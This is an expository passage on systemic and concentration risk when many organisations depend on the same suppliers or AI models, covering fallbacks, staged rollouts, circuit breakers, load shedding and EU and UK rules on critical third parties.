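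Organisations may skip drills even when the law requires them. Legal 500's *MFSA Dear CEO Letter* (2026) reports that Malta's financial supervisor found some firms without an approved testing programme, and some that didn't test all their important systems every year.

A second provider is a dependable fallback only if somebody has moved real work to it. Form3, a British payments company, runs its service on several cloud providers at once. It says this keeps payments moving when one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* (2026). This is the company's own claim, but the method makes sense, because people are likely to notice faults in a fallback they use every day. It does require idle capacity. If each of two equal providers has to be able to take over from the other, neither can run above half its capacity. With three, the limit is two-thirds.

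### Limiting the spread

A staged release limits how far a fault can spread by giving a new model to a few districts first. Suppose a fault takes two weeks to show. Releasing the model to all 100 districts at once exposes them to 200 district-weeks of bad decisions, while starting with two districts exposes them to four. If the model is good, though, the other 98 districts wait two weeks for the improvement. With a 2% chance of a serious fault, the delay is worth it if the fault would do more than 49 times as much harm per week as the improvement would do good. The delay is therefore easier to justify for a small gain in efficiency than for an urgent correction.

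On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without releasing it in stages. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, although CrowdStrike withdrew it in under 80 minutes. The company has since promised to release updates of this kind in stages.

A staged rollout can't reveal problems that appear only when everyone uses the model. For example, the best mill can fill orders from two districts, but orders from 100 districts would overload it.

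Automatic halts stop a process when a measured value moves too far. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a large fall in prices, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to apply them to more markets and use them more often. A badly designed halt can make matters worse. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it, acknowledging that investors may have hurried to sell before trading stopped.

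People can also put off trading shares, but they can't put off eating, so a food allocator needs a fallback during a halt, such as repeating last week's orders. A halt triggered by unusual orders would miss the bridge closure, because the faulty forecast would look like any other week's, so the trigger would have to be empty shelves.

Load shedding cuts off some users to save the rest. In Ohio in 2003, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load in time would have prevented the loss of 61,800 megawatts. If both outages last equally long, shedding that load is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cascade is above about 2.4%. An operator who followed that rule would often disconnect people when no cascade was coming, and would have to explain to them afterwards why they had been chosen. Agreeing on the order of disconnection in advance is easier than justifying it afterwards. Dividing a grid into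 separable regions, such as Québec, contains a failure without anyone having to choose whom to disconnect, but each region gets less help from its neighbours.

### When a safeguard creates a new connection

Companies installed CrowdStrike's product as a safeguard against attacks on their computers, and because so many chose the same product, it became a shared cause of failure.

Arrangements for sharing risk can endanger the whole system. Insurers pass some of their risks to reinsurers, which in turn pass some to one another. Each contract makes the company that buys it safer, at least on paper, but the contracts also leave reinsurers exposed to one another's losses. *A simulation of the insurance industry* cites an account by Cummins and Weiss of how these mutual exposures nearly brought down the insurance system in an episode known as the LMX spiral.

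*Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk* finds a similar trade-off in simulated networks of banks, where links let banks share losses but also spread failures. A small proportion of extreme shocks was enough to make isolated banks safer than well-connected ones, and in some networks adding or moving a few links had a disproportionate effect on the number of failures. The paper also cites a real network where a failure could reach nearly every bank, even though the network had only 3% of the possible links. A regulator therefore can't assume that a network with few links is safe, or that adding one more will make only a small difference.

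A firm that wants to be able to replace its AI model can put a layer of software between the model and its other systems. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* (2026), two British regulators noted in September 2026 publications that such layers can reduce dependence on one model or supplier. But every request then passes through the layer, so if many firms buy it from the same company, a failure in it could stop them all at once, even if they use different models.

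### EU and UK rules for critical suppliers

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to manage and test the technology they depend on. It also lets EU authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. The authorities have designated 19, including the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. The first annual report under the act attributes a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that risk managers doubt how much control the authorities will have over American cloud companies.

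The European Banking Authority published guidelines for other kinds of supplier in September 2026. Banks will have to monitor concentration and keep an exit strategy for suppliers that support critical functions, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026). But the guidelines have no start date yet and exclude payment networks and market information services (Legal 500, *Beyond Outsourcing*, 2026).

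The UK's rules on critical third parties took effect in January 2025 but apply only to suppliers that the Treasury has designated (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). It had designated none when Amazon Web Services failed that October. Regulators began overseeing the first four suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, on 13 July 2026. These companies must manage risks to their critical services and communicate openly during major incidents, while financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

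None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, though the cloud companies also sell AI models. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of firms' high-materiality systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). The chair of the parliamentary committee that had pressed for designations has said the government may eventually need to consider specific AI firms (HSF Kramer, *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). Designating an AI firm would take about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*.

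A larger gap is that UK oversight covers only the resilience of a supplier's services. BlackRock's Aladdin platform, for example, provides investment-management technology to many institutions. Regulators can ask whether it would survive a cyberattack, but these rules don't cover whether its users are all making the same investment mistake. Cecchetti and colleagues think dealing with similar models may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework for bank regulation.

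The EU's AI Act applies the term systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by how much computation their training used. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this may overlook smaller systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure. A small model that forecasts demand for every shop's orders would be far below the computation threshold. The act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but these mostly concern one system at a time.

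Responsibility is also hard to assign. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use them, and that customers may not know those weaknesses. They suggest dividing responsibility according to what each company knows and controls, with the regulated firm still primarily responsible. Microsoft, one of the designated suppliers, funded their research. Cecchetti and colleagues would consider giving AI providers a financial stake in the results, but say legal responsibility must be clear first.

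DORA and the UK regime cover only suppliers to the financial sector. Neither would let regulators designate a company because it forecast demand for every supermarket in Britain, however many people depended on those forecasts for food.
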